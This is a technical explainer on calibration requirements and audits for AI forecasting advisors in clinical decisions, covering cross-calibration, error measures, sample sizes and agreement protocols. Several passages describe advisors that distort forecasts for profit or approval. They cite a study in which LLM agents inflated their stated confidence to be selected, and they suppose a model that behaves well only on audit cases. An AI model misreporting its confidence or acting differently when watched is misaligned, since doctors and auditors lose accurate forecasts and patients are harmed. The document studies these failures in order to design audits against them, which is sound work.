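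The doctor may be able to repair both kinds of failure without the supplier's help. Shi and colleagues train a second predictor to forecast the outcome from the advisor's report and the message before it. With the 200 patients above, it would learn to predict 90% when the advisor reports 60% after the doctor said "high". This recovers the honest forecast only if different honest forecasts still lead to different reports after the same previous message.

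Cross-calibration also limits the selective vagueness that plain calibration allows. The company's model, for example, gave 62% for patients whose true chances were 50% or 70%. If the doctor's own forecasts tend to be lower for the patients at 50%, splitting the cases by those forecasts shows that the model pooled two groups. If the doctor's forecasts are unrelated to the difference, the model still passes the check. An advisor that meets the condition must therefore account for what the doctor knows, but it can still withhold information that only it has.

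Cross-calibration can also hold in only one direction. If the doctor's forecasts in the table were exactly 90% and 30%, they would be cross-calibrated with the advisor's, but the advisor's would still not be cross-calibrated with the doctor's. When it holds in both directions, p and q both equal E[y | p, q], so they are equal. If the two parties keep disagreeing, then at least one has not fully taken the other's forecast into account.

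### Conditions for a conversation

Conversation calibration applies this requirement in every round of an exchange. The first forecast must be calibrated, and each later one must be cross-calibrated with the message just before it. If p_k is the forecast in round k, then:

E[y | p_k, p_{k−1}] = p_k

The average covers only the cases where the conversation lasted until round k. With forecasts in steps of 10%, each round after the first has 121 groups. The doctor must also meet the condition in the rounds where the doctor speaks. *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, by Collina and colleagues, introduced the condition. The paper sorts the other party's forecasts into narrow bands because a person might name any number. It also shows how to turn any existing model into one that approximately satisfies the condition, whatever the other party says.

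A perfect Bayesian reasoner with a correct prior would also make forecasts that are unbiased given the whole conversation so far. The theorems on agreement don't need this, because they only compare each forecast with the one before it. If replies are cross-calibrated, the event happens in a fraction v of the cases where one party says v′ and the other then replies v. In these cases, the average squared error of the reply is therefore exactly (v − v′)² lower than that of the earlier forecast.

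In the 200-patient record, suppose the doctor hears 60% and replies with 90% or 30%. The average squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.15, a drop of 0.09, which is 0.3 squared. So each substantial disagreement improves accuracy by a definite amount. Since the error can't fall below zero, the number of such disagreements is limited. This argument doesn't use earlier messages, and it doesn't show whether the final forecast reflects everything both parties know.

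Requiring forecasts to be unbiased given the whole conversation would quickly become unmanageable. With 11 possible messages per round, there are 121 possible conversations after two rounds and about 1.8 million after six. If patients were grouped by conversation, nearly all of the groups would be empty. The same problem arises with more than two parties, and Collina and colleagues avoid it in the same way, by requiring calibration between pairs of parties instead of conditioning on everyone's forecasts at once.

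Many doctors would rather recommend a drug than state a probability. Conversation decision calibration suits them because it groups cases by action. In each round, and for every pair of actions a and a′, the speaker's forecasts must be unbiased among the cases where the speaker now recommends a and the other party has just recommended a′. With |A| possible actions, there are |A|² groups per round, so two drugs give four groups and ten treatments give 100. When there are several possible outcomes, the requirement applies separately to each outcome's probability, which multiplies the number of checks within the same groups.

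Within each group, the speaker's recommended action does at least as well on average as any other single action, including the one the other party has just recommended. Four groups are enough to reveal the failure in the 200-patient record. Suppose the advisor recommends the company's drug whenever it forecasts 60%, and the doctor had just suggested that drug for the first 100 patients and the standard drug for the rest. The advisor's forecasts are 30 points too low in one group and 30 points too high in the other.

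The parties can hold this kind of conversation without exchanging any numbers, but an auditor needs the model's numerical forecasts to test for bias. An auditor who has only the recommendations can calculate only how much the doctor would have gained by switching actions in each group. So it makes sense for the model to record its forecast with each recommendation, even if the doctor never looks at it.

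### Named patient groups

Forecasts can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong for a small group of patients, such as those who recently took antibiotics. Multicalibration requires the forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list. For every group g on the list, and with x standing for what the record shows about the patient, the condition is:

E[y | p, x in g] = p

Calibration within each patient group guarantees that the doctor could not have gained from a rule such as "switch drugs for anyone who recently took antibiotics". The groups may overlap, and whoever sets the requirement has to choose them. With 20 groups and 11 forecast values, there are 220 combinations, but requiring calibration for every possible mix of the 20 characteristics would raise that number to more than 11 million.

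With a rich enough list of groups, multicalibration also makes forecasts informative, which plain calibration does not. A model that predicts 55% for everyone would fail multicalibration if the list included a group with a different rate. Gopalan and Hu describe a result that a predictor multicalibrated on a rich enough list does about as well as any rule in a benchmark class, for every loss function in a large family.

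*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes that most measures of calibration use only pairs of forecasts and outcomes. Multicalibration also needs the characteristics that define the groups, so the record has to include them. Cross-calibration can take into account information missing from the record if it affects the doctor's forecast, as a patient's flinch at a light touch may. Multicalibration and cross-calibration cover different information, and neither implies the other.

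The table lists the conditions roughly from weakest to strongest, using an example with two drugs and forecasts in steps of 10%. Conversation decision calibration comes before cross-calibration because its groups are coarser, although it has to hold in every round.

| Condition | What defines a group | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Decision calibration | The advisor's recommended action | 2 |
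| Calibration | The advisor's forecast | 11 |
| Conversation decision calibration | Both parties' latest recommended actions | 4 per round |
| Cross-calibration | Both parties' forecasts | 121 |
| Conversation calibration | Both parties' latest forecasts | 121 per round |
| Multicalibration, 20 patient groups | The advisor's forecast and a patient group | 220 |

### Measuring the size of a failure

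No real model meets any of these conditions exactly, so a requirement must also specify how to measure the error and how much to allow. The usual measure is *expected calibration error*, the average gap between each forecast and the observed frequency, weighted by how often the forecast occurs. For the 50 patients with forecasts of 70% and 90%, it is 0.2. *Distance to calibration* is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. Changing all 50 forecasts to 78% would make them perfectly calibrated and would move them by about 0.1 on average, so the distance is at most about 0.1.

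Neither number says directly what a doctor would lose. The first doctor had no swap regret with those forecasts and the second lost 0.1 per patient. Hu and Wu proposed *calibration decision loss*, which is the largest swap regret that the forecasts could cause in any decision with utilities between 0 and 1. They showed that it always lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error:

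(expected calibration error)² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × (expected calibration error)

This range is wide, and examples from Gopalan and Hu and from Hu and Wu show that both ends are possible.

| Record | Distance to calibration | Expected calibration error | Calibration decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50%, when the event happens 55% of the time | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Forecasts spread evenly over the range, each 5 points too high | 0.05 | 0.05 | About 0.003 |
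| 51% before every event and 49% before every non-event, in equal numbers | At most 0.01 | 0.49 | At least 0.24 |

In the first record, someone who earns 1 for guessing the outcome correctly and breaks ties towards "no" is right 45% of the time instead of 55%. In the second, only forecasts up to five points above the person's threshold lead to a wrong choice. These make up about 5% of cases and reduce the payoff by about 0.05 each on average, so the average loss over all cases is roughly 0.0025. Errors spread over many forecast values therefore reduce the payoff much less than one would expect from the expected calibration error.

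The third record's distance to calibration is tiny, because changing every forecast to 50% would make it perfectly calibrated. But the forecasts as they stand reveal every outcome, and anyone who takes them at face value misses this. A doctor with a threshold of 60% who took them at face value would give everyone the standard drug and earn 60 units per 100 patients, while one who had learned what 51% means in this record would earn 80. The first doctor is no worse off than with a flat forecast of 50%, so the large calibration decision loss here reflects a missed gain rather than harm caused by following the forecasts.

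Expected calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.49 when the forecasts in this record move by a single point. Distance to calibration changes smoothly, and simple algorithms can reduce it faster, so Collina and colleagues use it for conversation calibration. It is enough for their purpose because a small change in forecasts changes squared error only slightly. Calibration decision loss has the clearest meaning for a decision-maker, but nobody can estimate it reliably from a finite record without changing how people respond to the forecasts.

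### Matching the condition to the use

For a fixed decision with known utilities, decision calibration is enough to guarantee zero swap regret from following the advisor's recommendations. If the doctor forms a view before seeing the advice, it is worth splitting the cases by that view too. With two drugs, this raises the number of groups from two to four, and it would detect an advisor that ignores the doctor's view. The natural measure of failure is the doctor's own swap regret. The doctor should repeat the check whenever the utilities change, for example when a better alternative drug arrives, because this moves the threshold that defines the groups.

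A hospital buying one model for many departments doesn't know every decision that the forecasts will inform. It should require full calibration or, if there are many possible outcomes, decision calibration for all decisions with up to K actions. For a yes-or-no outcome, a limit of 0.05 on expected calibration error guarantees that no user has swap regret above 0.10 per case, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The hospital could add multicalibration for groups of patients who are especially likely to suffer from a wrong forecast, if it has enough past cases for each group.

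For a conversation, the choice depends on what the doctor is willing to say. Conversation calibration suits a doctor who gives probabilities, and conversation decision calibration suits one who names treatments. Distance to calibration is enough to show that a numerical exchange will make progress, but it doesn't limit what the doctor could lose by acting on the final number, as the third record shows. A hospital that also wants to limit that loss should set a separate limit on the expected calibration error of the final forecasts.

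## Checking the condition from a record of past cases

An audit compares the advisor's forecasts with what happened, one group of cases at a time. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to collect enough cases and to make sure they are a fair sample.

If the doctor's hospital runs the audit, it should settle the utilities, the groups, the tolerance and the counting date before the first patient. Choosing the groups afterwards could let the hospital find a bad one by chance, or let a supplier pick a set that makes its AI look good. The audit then has five steps.

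1. For each patient, before anyone knows the outcome, the hospital logs the model's version and inputs, the model's forecast and recommendation, and the drug the doctor prescribes. It also logs the doctor's own forecast or preferred drug, which the doctor writes down before seeing the advice. The hospital should keep this log itself, so that the supplier can't edit a forecast after the lab culture comes back.
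2. The hospital adds the outcome when it arrives.
3. It sorts the cases into the groups that the chosen condition requires. For decision calibration, these are the recommended actions.
4. In each group, it subtracts the average forecast from the observed frequency to get the gap.
5. It compares each gap with the tolerance. A group can pass, fail or have too few cases for a verdict.

If the forecasts for a group are off by a steady amount, the hospital can recalibrate by shifting them that much. It then has to test the corrected forecasts on new patients, because they will fit the old ones automatically. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that a decision-maker's swap regret equals the payoff they would gain from replacing each forecast with the true frequency, so the hospital can estimate beforehand whether a correction is worth making. If the forecasts fail for only one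 group, such as patients who recently took antibiotics, doctors can ignore the model for that group and keep using it for other patients. The hospital should stop using the model if it fails again after recalibration, or if the gap keeps changing direction, because no fixed shift would correct it. Jain and Perchet mention an intermediary that forwards forecasts only while the sender is passing the test. The hospital's records software could do this, so individual doctors wouldn't have to follow the audit.

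### How many cases the audit needs

Even a perfectly calibrated model shows gaps by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded numbers, limits how large they are likely to be. With n cases in a group, the observed gap differs from the true gap by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With m groups, the probability that this happens in at least one of them is at most m times as large. Setting that total to δ and solving for n gives the number of cases each group needs:

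n ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

For example, a clinic that chooses between four antibiotics, with a tolerance ε of 0.05 and a total error probability δ of 0.05, needs 1,016 cases per group, or about 4,100 in all. The per-group figure is ln(160), about 5.08, divided by 0.005. If the clinic also splits the cases by the antibiotic the doctor preferred, it needs 1,293 cases for each of the sixteen pairs. The table assumes a yes-or-no outcome and cases that spread evenly over the groups.

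| How the audit groups cases | Groups | Cases per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended action, two drugs | 2 | 877 | 1,754 |
| Recommended action, four drugs | 4 | 1,016 | 4,064 |
| Advisor's forecast, in steps of 10% | 11 | 1,218 | 13,398 |
| Both parties' preferred actions, four drugs | 16 | 1,293 | 20,688 |
| Both parties' forecasts, in steps of 10% | 121 | 1,697 | 205,337 |

The number of cases needed per group grows slowly, but the total grows quickly because there are more groups to fill. A doctor who sees 1,000 skin infections a year would need four years to collect enough cases for the second row, so a hospital or a network of hospitals is better placed to run the audit.

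Suppose the hospital fails the model if any group has an observed gap above 5 percentage points. A model with no bias then fails with probability at most 5%, and a model with a true gap above 10 points in some group fails with probability at least 95%. A model with true gaps between 0 and 10 points could pass or fail. A pass is therefore good evidence against gaps above 10 points, but not against gaps of 6 or 7. With two drugs and the doctor's utilities, gaps of 10 points cause at most 0.10 of swap regret per patient. To rule out gaps above 5 points, the hospital would have to lower the threshold to 2.5 points, and with four groups it would then need 4,061 cases per group.

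A test based on the normal approximation needs about 620 cases in each of four groups instead of 1,016. But Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) note in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that detecting forecasts inflated by an amount Δ takes a number of cases proportional to 1/Δ², and that no test can improve on that rate.

Large failures can be detected with far fewer cases. With n cases in each group, chance alone can produce gaps of up to √(ln(2m/δ)/(2n)), which is 16 points for four groups of 100. In the earlier record of 200 patients, the model forecast 60% for everyone, while the true frequency was 90% for half of them and 30% for the rest. Those 30-point gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

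The bound assumes that one patient's result doesn't make another's more likely. An outbreak violates this assumption, because a hundred patients who caught the same resistant strain are closer to one independent case than to a hundred. The bound still holds if the model adapts its forecasts to earlier results, provided that every forecast precedes its outcome and the hospital counts a fixed number of cases per group, such as the first 1,016.

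Groups are rarely equal in size. If a pair of actions occurs in 1% of cases, the hospital would need about 129,000 patients to collect 1,293 cases of it. Jain and Perchet's test avoids this delay by weighting each gap by how often the forecast occurs. A 10-point gap in 1% of patients then adds only 0.001 to the total. This reflects the gap's small effect on the average, but the hospital learns little about those patients.

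### Auditing continuously

These sample sizes assume that the hospital checks the record once, when it is complete. If the hospital checks after every patient and acts on the first suspicious gap, the chance of a false alarm grows with each check. With a limit fixed at, say, two standard errors, even a perfectly calibrated model will eventually fail the check.

The simplest remedy is to divide δ among the planned looks. Twelve monthly looks at four groups make 48 comparisons, so a tolerance of 5 points requires 1,513 cases per group instead of 1,016. At an early look with only 100 cases in a group, the hospital should react only to gaps above 19 points. For an audit with no end date, the hospital can allow an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)) at look number k, because these amounts never add up to more than δ. At the hundredth look, a tolerance of 5 points requires about 2,860 cases per group,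 which is less than three times the number needed for a single look. Continuous auditing can also catch a badly biased model in the first few months.

### Measuring error when forecasts rarely repeat

Many models produce forecasts, such as 63.17%, that almost never repeat, so grouping patients by exact forecast leaves one patient in nearly every group. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) calls an error measure *testable* if a finite record is enough to estimate it reliably, and *actionable* if a small value guarantees good decisions. Expected calibration error is actionable, but it isn't testable when forecasts vary continuously. Distance to calibration is testable, but a small value doesn't guarantee good decisions.

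Bairaktari and colleagues use a simple example to show that no measure can both limit the swap regret of everyone who best-responds to the exact forecasts and shrink to zero on longer and longer records from a calibrated model. Suppose the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No value repeats, so in hindsight a swap rule could replace each forecast with the outcome that followed it. For someone whose loss is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the measured swap regret is therefore at least 1/9 however long the record gets, although the true swap regret is zero.

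Rossellini and colleagues give up some of the swaps. Their *cutoff calibration error* covers every interval of forecasts, such as "60% or more", and takes the largest total bias in any of them:

cutoff calibration error = the maximum over intervals I of |E[(y − p) · 1{p in I}]|

For a choice between two actions, the decision-maker could gain at most twice this error by switching to any rule that keeps the forecasts in order, such as moving the threshold from 60% to 70%. The guarantee doesn't cover rules such as carrying an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%, which the authors think nobody would adopt. The error in estimating the measure shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as in the Hoeffding calculation.

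Bairaktari and colleagues keep all the swaps and change how people use the forecasts. Their measure, *soft-binned calibration decision loss*, randomly rounds each forecast to one of two neighbouring grid points, with probabilities that preserve its average. It then measures the loss that the rounded forecasts could cause. A finer grid loses less detail but leaves fewer cases at each point, so the measure uses the grid whose spacing about equals the measured loss. The decision-maker must round in the same way before acting. Their swap regret is then at most 4α for any decision with utilities from 0 to 1, where α is the value of the measure.

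With α = 0.05, for example, the grid has steps of 1/32. A forecast of 70% becomes 68.75% three times out of five and 71.875% otherwise, and swap regret is guaranteed to be at most 0.20. This limit is loose for a doctor with one known decision, who can test two groups directly, but it holds for every department that might use the forecasts.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, estimating the new measure to within 0.05 takes about 400 cases, compared with about 8,000 for the best binned version of expected calibration error. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that the estimation error of any measure with the same guarantee can't shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of cases.

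In the simulations, the new measure varied least from sample to sample in most settings. When a model's forecasts were reversed, so that high forecasts went with low frequencies, cutoff calibration error no longer tracked swap regret. The new measure still tracked it moderately well, even for people who didn't round, and binned expected calibration error tracked it most closely of the three. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, which it describes as testable and actionable.

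### When the record is not a fair sample

These calculations all assume that the record has the outcome for every patient or a fair sample. The doctor's lab cultures provide this. Suppose instead that the record only shows whether patients recovered on the company's drug. In the earlier example, 10 of the 30 patients with a 70% forecast flinched at a light touch. A perceptive doctor gives those 10 the standard drug, and 17 of the other 20 recover. The observed recovery rate is 85%, so a perfectly calibrated forecast looks 15 points too low. Forecasts below 60% can't be checked, because those patients never take the company's drug.

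If a separate test can reveal the missing outcome, the hospital can apply it to a random sample. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes audits of this kind. The auditor sets each case's probability of being checked in advance, draws the sample after the reports are in, and divides each checked result by that probability. If the lab tests one in ten of the patients who took the standard drug, each result counts ten times. The totals are then correct on average, but they become noisier as checks become rarer.

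No lab test can show whether a patient would have recovered on a drug they didn't take. To learn that, the hospital would have to assign some treatments at random. This is acceptable only where doctors consider the drugs about equally good, so forecasts far from the threshold would remain unchecked.

Delayed outcomes cause a similar bias if failures show up sooner than recoveries. Suppose 70 of 100 patients with a 70% forecast will recover, but failures usually show within a week while recoveries can take a month to confirm. After a week the record might contain 24 failures and 20 recoveries, a success rate of 45%. The hospital should set a follow-up date for every patient in advance and count only patients whose date has passed. Waiting does not help with patients who never return. If 5% of a group's outcomes are missing, the group's recovery rate could be anywhere in a range 5 points wide,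 which is as large as the tolerance.

If the true frequency drifts, a model can pass the check on average even though its forecasts are wrong in each period. Suppose the model forecasts 65% throughout, while growing resistance lowers the true frequency from 75% in the first year to 55% in the second. The two-year average is 65%, so the model passes, but in the second year the standard drug would have been better for these patients. Splitting the record by year would reveal this. With four groups in each year, the hospital needs 1,154 cases per group, or about 9,200 in all. Shorter periods reveal changes sooner but require more patients overall. A new version of the model needs a new record, since the old one describes a different advisor.

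The advisor may also be able to tell test cases from live ones. This could happen with a supplier's own validation set, because the model's training data may have included those patients. It could also happen if the lab cultures only samples from inpatients and the model's inputs show who is an inpatient. The model could then be accurate for inpatients and slanted for everyone else, and the audit would not detect this. The hospital can prevent the problem by drawing the audit sample at random from live patients after the model's forecasts are fixed.

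### Passing without any knowledge

Even when the record is complete and representative, an ignorant forecaster can pass the check by randomizing its forecasts. Foster and Vohra prove this in *Asymptotic Calibration* by treating forecasting as a game against Nature.

The proof depends on randomness. Suppose Nature makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. A forecaster with a fixed rule is always badly wrong, because it rains every time after low forecasts and never after high ones. But if the forecaster picks at random between 49% and 51%, and Nature has to choose the weather before seeing the pick, Nature can no longer reliably contradict the forecast. The forecaster adjusts the odds of picking each neighbouring value according to past errors, so that the gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies shrink over time. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster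 online calibration without randomization*, report that with such methods, the error beyond a small fixed tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T forecasts. This holds even if Nature sees everything except the random draws.

*A nonmanipulable test* (2009) reviews proofs that an ignorant forecaster can also pass generalised calibration tests and other, more elaborate tests that use only the forecasts and outcomes that actually occurred. A test can avoid this problem by examining the forecaster's whole theory, including what it would have forecast after events that never happened. A drug company is unlikely to disclose its whole theory, and an audit by definition works without it.

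In an ordinary clinic, an ignorant advisor could pass the calibration check more simply, by always forecasting a drug's overall success rate, as long as that rate is steady.

### Checking that the forecasts are informative

The usual second check is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. It is the sum of miscalibration and how much outcomes vary among cases with the same forecast. Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate this with weather that alternates between rainy and dry days. A forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

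The next table applies the score to the drug that works in 30 of 100 patients. The vague advisor is the one that mixed 30 failures with the 30 successes to get more prescriptions.

| Advisor | Forecasts | Brier score | Doctor's gain per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | 100% for 30 patients, 0% for 70 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Vague | 50% for 60 patients, 0% for 40 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Base rate only | 30% for all 100 patients | 0.21 | 0 |

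All three advisors are perfectly calibrated, so their scores differ only because some are more informative than others. The vague advisor beats the base rate because it correctly identifies 40 patients whom the drug won't help. But this doctor would have withheld the drug from those patients anyway, so identifying them doesn't increase the doctor's utility. The hospital should therefore calculate the doctor's utility as well as the Brier score.

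A score of 0.15 doesn't show whether the advisor is leaving out useful information, because it might be the best score possible with the available data. The hospital needs a comparison, such as a reference model that it trains on the same inputs and tests on the same later patients. If the reference model scores 0.05, the inputs contain information that the advisor isn't passing on. By Hoeffding's inequality again, about 2,950 patients are enough to estimate the difference between the two scores to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

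A smaller distortion can leave the doctor worse off while barely changing the Brier score. In the skin infection example, the company's model reported 62% for 20 patients whose true chance was 50% and 30 whose true chance was 70%. Its Brier score over all 100 patients is 0.184, against 0.179 for the full forecasts. The hospital can find the distortion more easily by checking cross-calibration with the reference model in place of the doctor, which means grouping the advisor's forecasts according to the reference model's. If the reference model separates the two kinds of patient, the advisor's 62% is 12 points too high for the first group and 8 points too low for the second. With two groups and a tolerance of 6 points, 609 patients in each group are enough to detect the 12-point gap.

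The hospital can use the reference model's forecasts for patients affected by a gap between the advisor and the reference, whatever its cause. Finding no gap doesn't rule out a problem with the advisor, because the reference may be a poor model or the company may be withholding information that was never among the shared inputs, such as unpublished trial results.

### When the advisor cares about its score

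If a supplier trains its model to do well in audits, the choice of score affects the forecasts. Calibration error is a poor choice because minimising it trains the model to be vague. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that under the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the overall average forecast never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. When the true chances are spread between 1/3 and 2/3, a constant forecast of 50% has an expected calibration error close to zero in a long record, while forecasting the exact true chances gives a measured error of at least 1/3.

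The same problem occurs when forecasts and outcomes arrive one at a time. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) gives a case in which a truthful forecaster's total distance from calibration over T forecasts grows at least as fast as √T, while another forecaster's grows no faster than a power of log T. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes a related problem with U-calibration error, the largest regret that any decision-maker would have for not taking a single fixed action throughout. Each score used in this error rewards truthful forecasts, but taking the worst case over all the scores removes that reward.

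Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that truthful forecasts minimise on average. For each possible cut-off, it adds up the forecast errors below and above the cut-off separately, squares the two totals, adds the squares and divides by the square of the number of cases. The score is the average over all cut-offs. Under this measure, a model gains nothing on average by being vague, but it loses very little. For the 30% drug, a model that always forecasts 30% has an expected score of only 0.0021 over 100 patients, against 0 for a fully informative model. The difference shrinks as the record grows, so the hospital would still need the Brier score to tell informative forecasts from vague ones.

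The Brier score also rewards truthful forecasts, but only if the advisor has no other stake in them. Lovén and Tarkoma study an advisor that also benefits when its forecast is approved. Suppose a hospital lets a model start a treatment without review if the forecast is high enough, and the treatment is worthwhile when the chance of success is at least 40%. In the paper's worked example, an advisor that reports r when its honest forecast is p loses (r − p)², and it gains 0.09 on the same scale if the forecast is approved.

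If the hospital approves reports of 40% or more, an advisor with an honest forecast of 10% can report 40% for a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09, the largest it will accept to get a patient approved. The hospital would then approve every patient whose honest forecast is above 10%. If it requires 70%, the advisor will inflate a forecast that far only when the honest figure is at least 40%, so the hospital approves exactly the right patients. But the advisor will report every honest forecast between 40% and 70% as 70%.

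Making approval more gradual doesn't solve this. If the probability of approval equals the report, the advisor adds 4.5 points to every forecast. The hospital can subtract those points, but a patient with a 20% chance still gets the treatment about a quarter of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the best rule is never a straight line unless approval is worth too much to the advisor. A hospital that chooses the best rule therefore gives the advisor a reason to distort its forecasts.

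The rule doesn't need a sudden jump, however. The probability of approval can rise continuously from 0 at a 40% forecast to 1 at a 70% forecast and still select the right patients, provided that it rises steeply enough, which in the example means by at least 6.7 percentage points per point of forecast. An earlier version of the paper said that sharp thresholds preserve calibration, but the revised version shows that they only make the approvals correct.

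Inflation does no harm if the hospital uses the number only for approval, but it matters if a doctor also reads the number, as with a triage score, one of the paper's examples. If the honest forecasts behind reports of 70% are spread evenly between 40% and 70%, those patients have an average chance of 55%. A calibration audit would reveal that gap, and the hospital could avoid it by not tying approval to the forecast that doctors see. To set the right bar, the hospital also has to know how much the advisor values approval relative to accuracy. If approval is worth more than 0.36 in this example, no fixed bar works, because the advisor would gain more from approval than it would lose in accuracy by reporting even 100% for some patients below 40%.

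Language models inflate their confidence when it helps them. Zhou and colleagues put models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families in groups of six, where the system selected the two most confident, and told them how their reports would affect their payoffs. Stated confidence rose by about 22 percentage points compared with a neutral request, and 96% of the agents that could gain by crossing the selection cutoff did so. Adding a Brier penalty reduced the rise to 7 points, but 52% still crossed. Near a cutoff, a small exaggeration d increases the expected penalty only in proportion to d², while selection brings a fixed gain, so a finite penalty can't deter every exaggeration.

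Zhou and colleagues also tested a payment rule that subtracts the value of being selected before adding the accuracy score. With a tool that calculated the expected payoffs, only 2% of agents crossed the cutoff, compared with 75% under the Brier penalty alone. The rule works only if whoever runs the system knows how much the advisor gains from being selected and can cancel that gain. Even a small remaining gain can make exaggeration worthwhile near the cutoff. A drug company's profit on each prescription comes from outside the hospital's system, so the hospital would have to estimate that profit before offsetting it.

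## Running a conversation that ends in agreement

If a model sends only a single forecast, the doctor has to combine it with whatever they noticed in the examination room. Collina and colleagues designed a protocol in which the model and the doctor combine their information by taking turns. The protocol runs as follows for each patient.

1. The model reads the patient's record and sends a forecast.
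2. The doctor, who has examined the patient, replies with a forecast. In another version, both parties name a preferred drug instead.
3. If the two latest messages are close enough, the conversation ends. Otherwise the model sends a new forecast, the doctor replies again, and so on.
4. The doctor prescribes on the basis of the last message.
5. The lab result arrives. Both parties see it and can use it to improve their forecasts for later patients.

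Two forecasts are "close enough" when they differ by less than a tolerance ε, such as 10 percentage points. The parties never exchange their reasons or data. *Collaborative Prediction via Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Goel, 2025) lists this as an advantage, because the two kinds of data may be incompatible. For example, the doctor does not have to find a way to type in how a patient reacted to touch.

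The protocol's guarantees require both parties to be conversation-calibrated, meaning that in every round, each party's forecasts are right on average after each possible last message from the other.

### Why large disagreements cannot last

Take all the cases in which one party said v′ and the other replied v. If the reply is calibrated, the event happens in a fraction v of these cases. Anyone who gave the same forecast x in all of them would have an average squared error of

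v(1 − x)² + (1 − v)x² = v(1 − v) + (x − v)²

The last term is zero for the reply, x = v, but adds an error of (v′ − v)² for the earlier forecast, x = v′. The same holds in every group of cases, so each calibrated reply lowers the average squared error by the average squared change in the forecast.

In the earlier record of 200 patients, the doctor's reply moves every forecast by 30 points, so the error falls by 0.3².

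| Round | Speaker | Forecast for the first 100 patients | Forecast for the other 100 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 2 | Doctor | 90% | 30% | 0.15 |
| 3 | Model | 90% | 30% | 0.15 |

In round 3 the model has nothing to add, and the conversation ends.

Squared error cannot fall below zero, which limits how often the parties can disagree. Suppose that in some round they disagree in a share s of cases, meaning the reply differs from the last message by at least ε. The average squared error then falls by at least ε²s in that round. It starts at 1 or less, so these falls add up to at most 1, and the average conversation contains at most 1/ε² disagreements. With a tolerance of 10 points (ε = 0.1), the limit is 100. Some conversations can contain more, but at most a share δ of them can contain 1/(ε²δ) or more.

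A calibrated first forecast improves these numbers. When the forecast is p, its average squared error is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The average conversation then contains at most 25 disagreements.

The argument compares only two consecutive messages, so how a conversation reached them doesn't matter. Goel illustrates this with invented conversations. In one, the person says 22%, the AI replies 49%, and the conversation ends at 92%. In another, the person says 25%, the AI replies 52%, and the conversation ends at 27%. Conversation calibration still groups the two opening replies together and requires the event to happen in about half of such cases.

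A hospital can also limit conversations to, say, four rounds, even if the parties have not agreed by then. Each calibrated reply is at least as accurate on average as the message before it, so stopping early keeps the accuracy gained so far.

The accuracy guarantee compares the last forecast with the model's first forecast and the doctor's first reply. It doesn't cover the judgement the doctor would have made alone, because the doctor replies only after seeing the model's number. The guarantee holds whichever party speaks first, so the hospital can include that judgement by letting the doctor start.

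### Exchanging preferred drugs

In the second version of the protocol, each party names the drug that maximizes the doctor's expected utility under its own forecast. They agree when each considers the other's choice to be within ε of the best.

Progress now means an increase in the doctor's utility instead of a decrease in squared error. Conversation decision calibration makes the replying party's forecasts unbiased for each pair of drugs named, so the utility this party expects from either drug matches the drug's average utility in those cases. If the party expects the new drug to be better by at least ε, it is better by at least ε on average.

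In the 200-patient record, if the model recommends the company's drug for everyone and the doctor replies by naming the standard drug for the second 100 patients, the total rises from 120 units to 150.

A disagreement of size ε raises utility by ε, and utility lies between 0 and 1, so conversations contain at most 1/ε disagreements on average. At most a fraction δ of conversations contain 1/(εδ) or more. The limits for forecasts are higher because a disagreement of size ε lowers squared error by only ε².

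The proof relies only on the replying party's view of the two drugs, but the paper's definition of agreement also requires the other party to accept the reply. A hospital that wants the guarantee on length should therefore end the conversation as soon as the replying party considers the last suggestion good enough.

### How many rounds, and after how many patients

The table gives the limits for a tolerance of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, so they hold for 90% of patients. The last column shows how many cases must pass, ignoring constant factors, before the guarantee applies if both parties use the conversion algorithms described below.

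| What the parties exchange | Most rounds, perfect calibration | Most rounds, approximate calibration | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 1/(ε²δ) = 1,000 | 2/(ε²δ) = 2,000 | 1/(ε⁶δ³) = 1 billion |
| Preferred drug, out of two | 1/(εδ) = 100 | 2/(εδ) = 200 | 2⁵/(ε²δ²) = 320,000 |

For approximately calibrated parties that exchange actions, the paper states a limit of 1/(εδ) + 1 rounds, which is 101 here. Its proof counts the gain from two rounds as the gain from each round, and correcting this raises the limit to about 200.

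The number of cases required is a more serious obstacle than the number of rounds. With the constants in the paper's proof, the guarantee for forecasts requires nearly 14 trillion patients. The number is so large because the theorem makes no assumption about how outcomes arise and holds even if an adversary chooses them. No adversary chooses the outcomes of ordinary patients, but the theorem doesn't show how much sooner the guarantee would apply to them. A hospital should therefore treat the theorem as a reason to expect progress, and use its own record to check whether the parties are calibrated and how long their conversations last.

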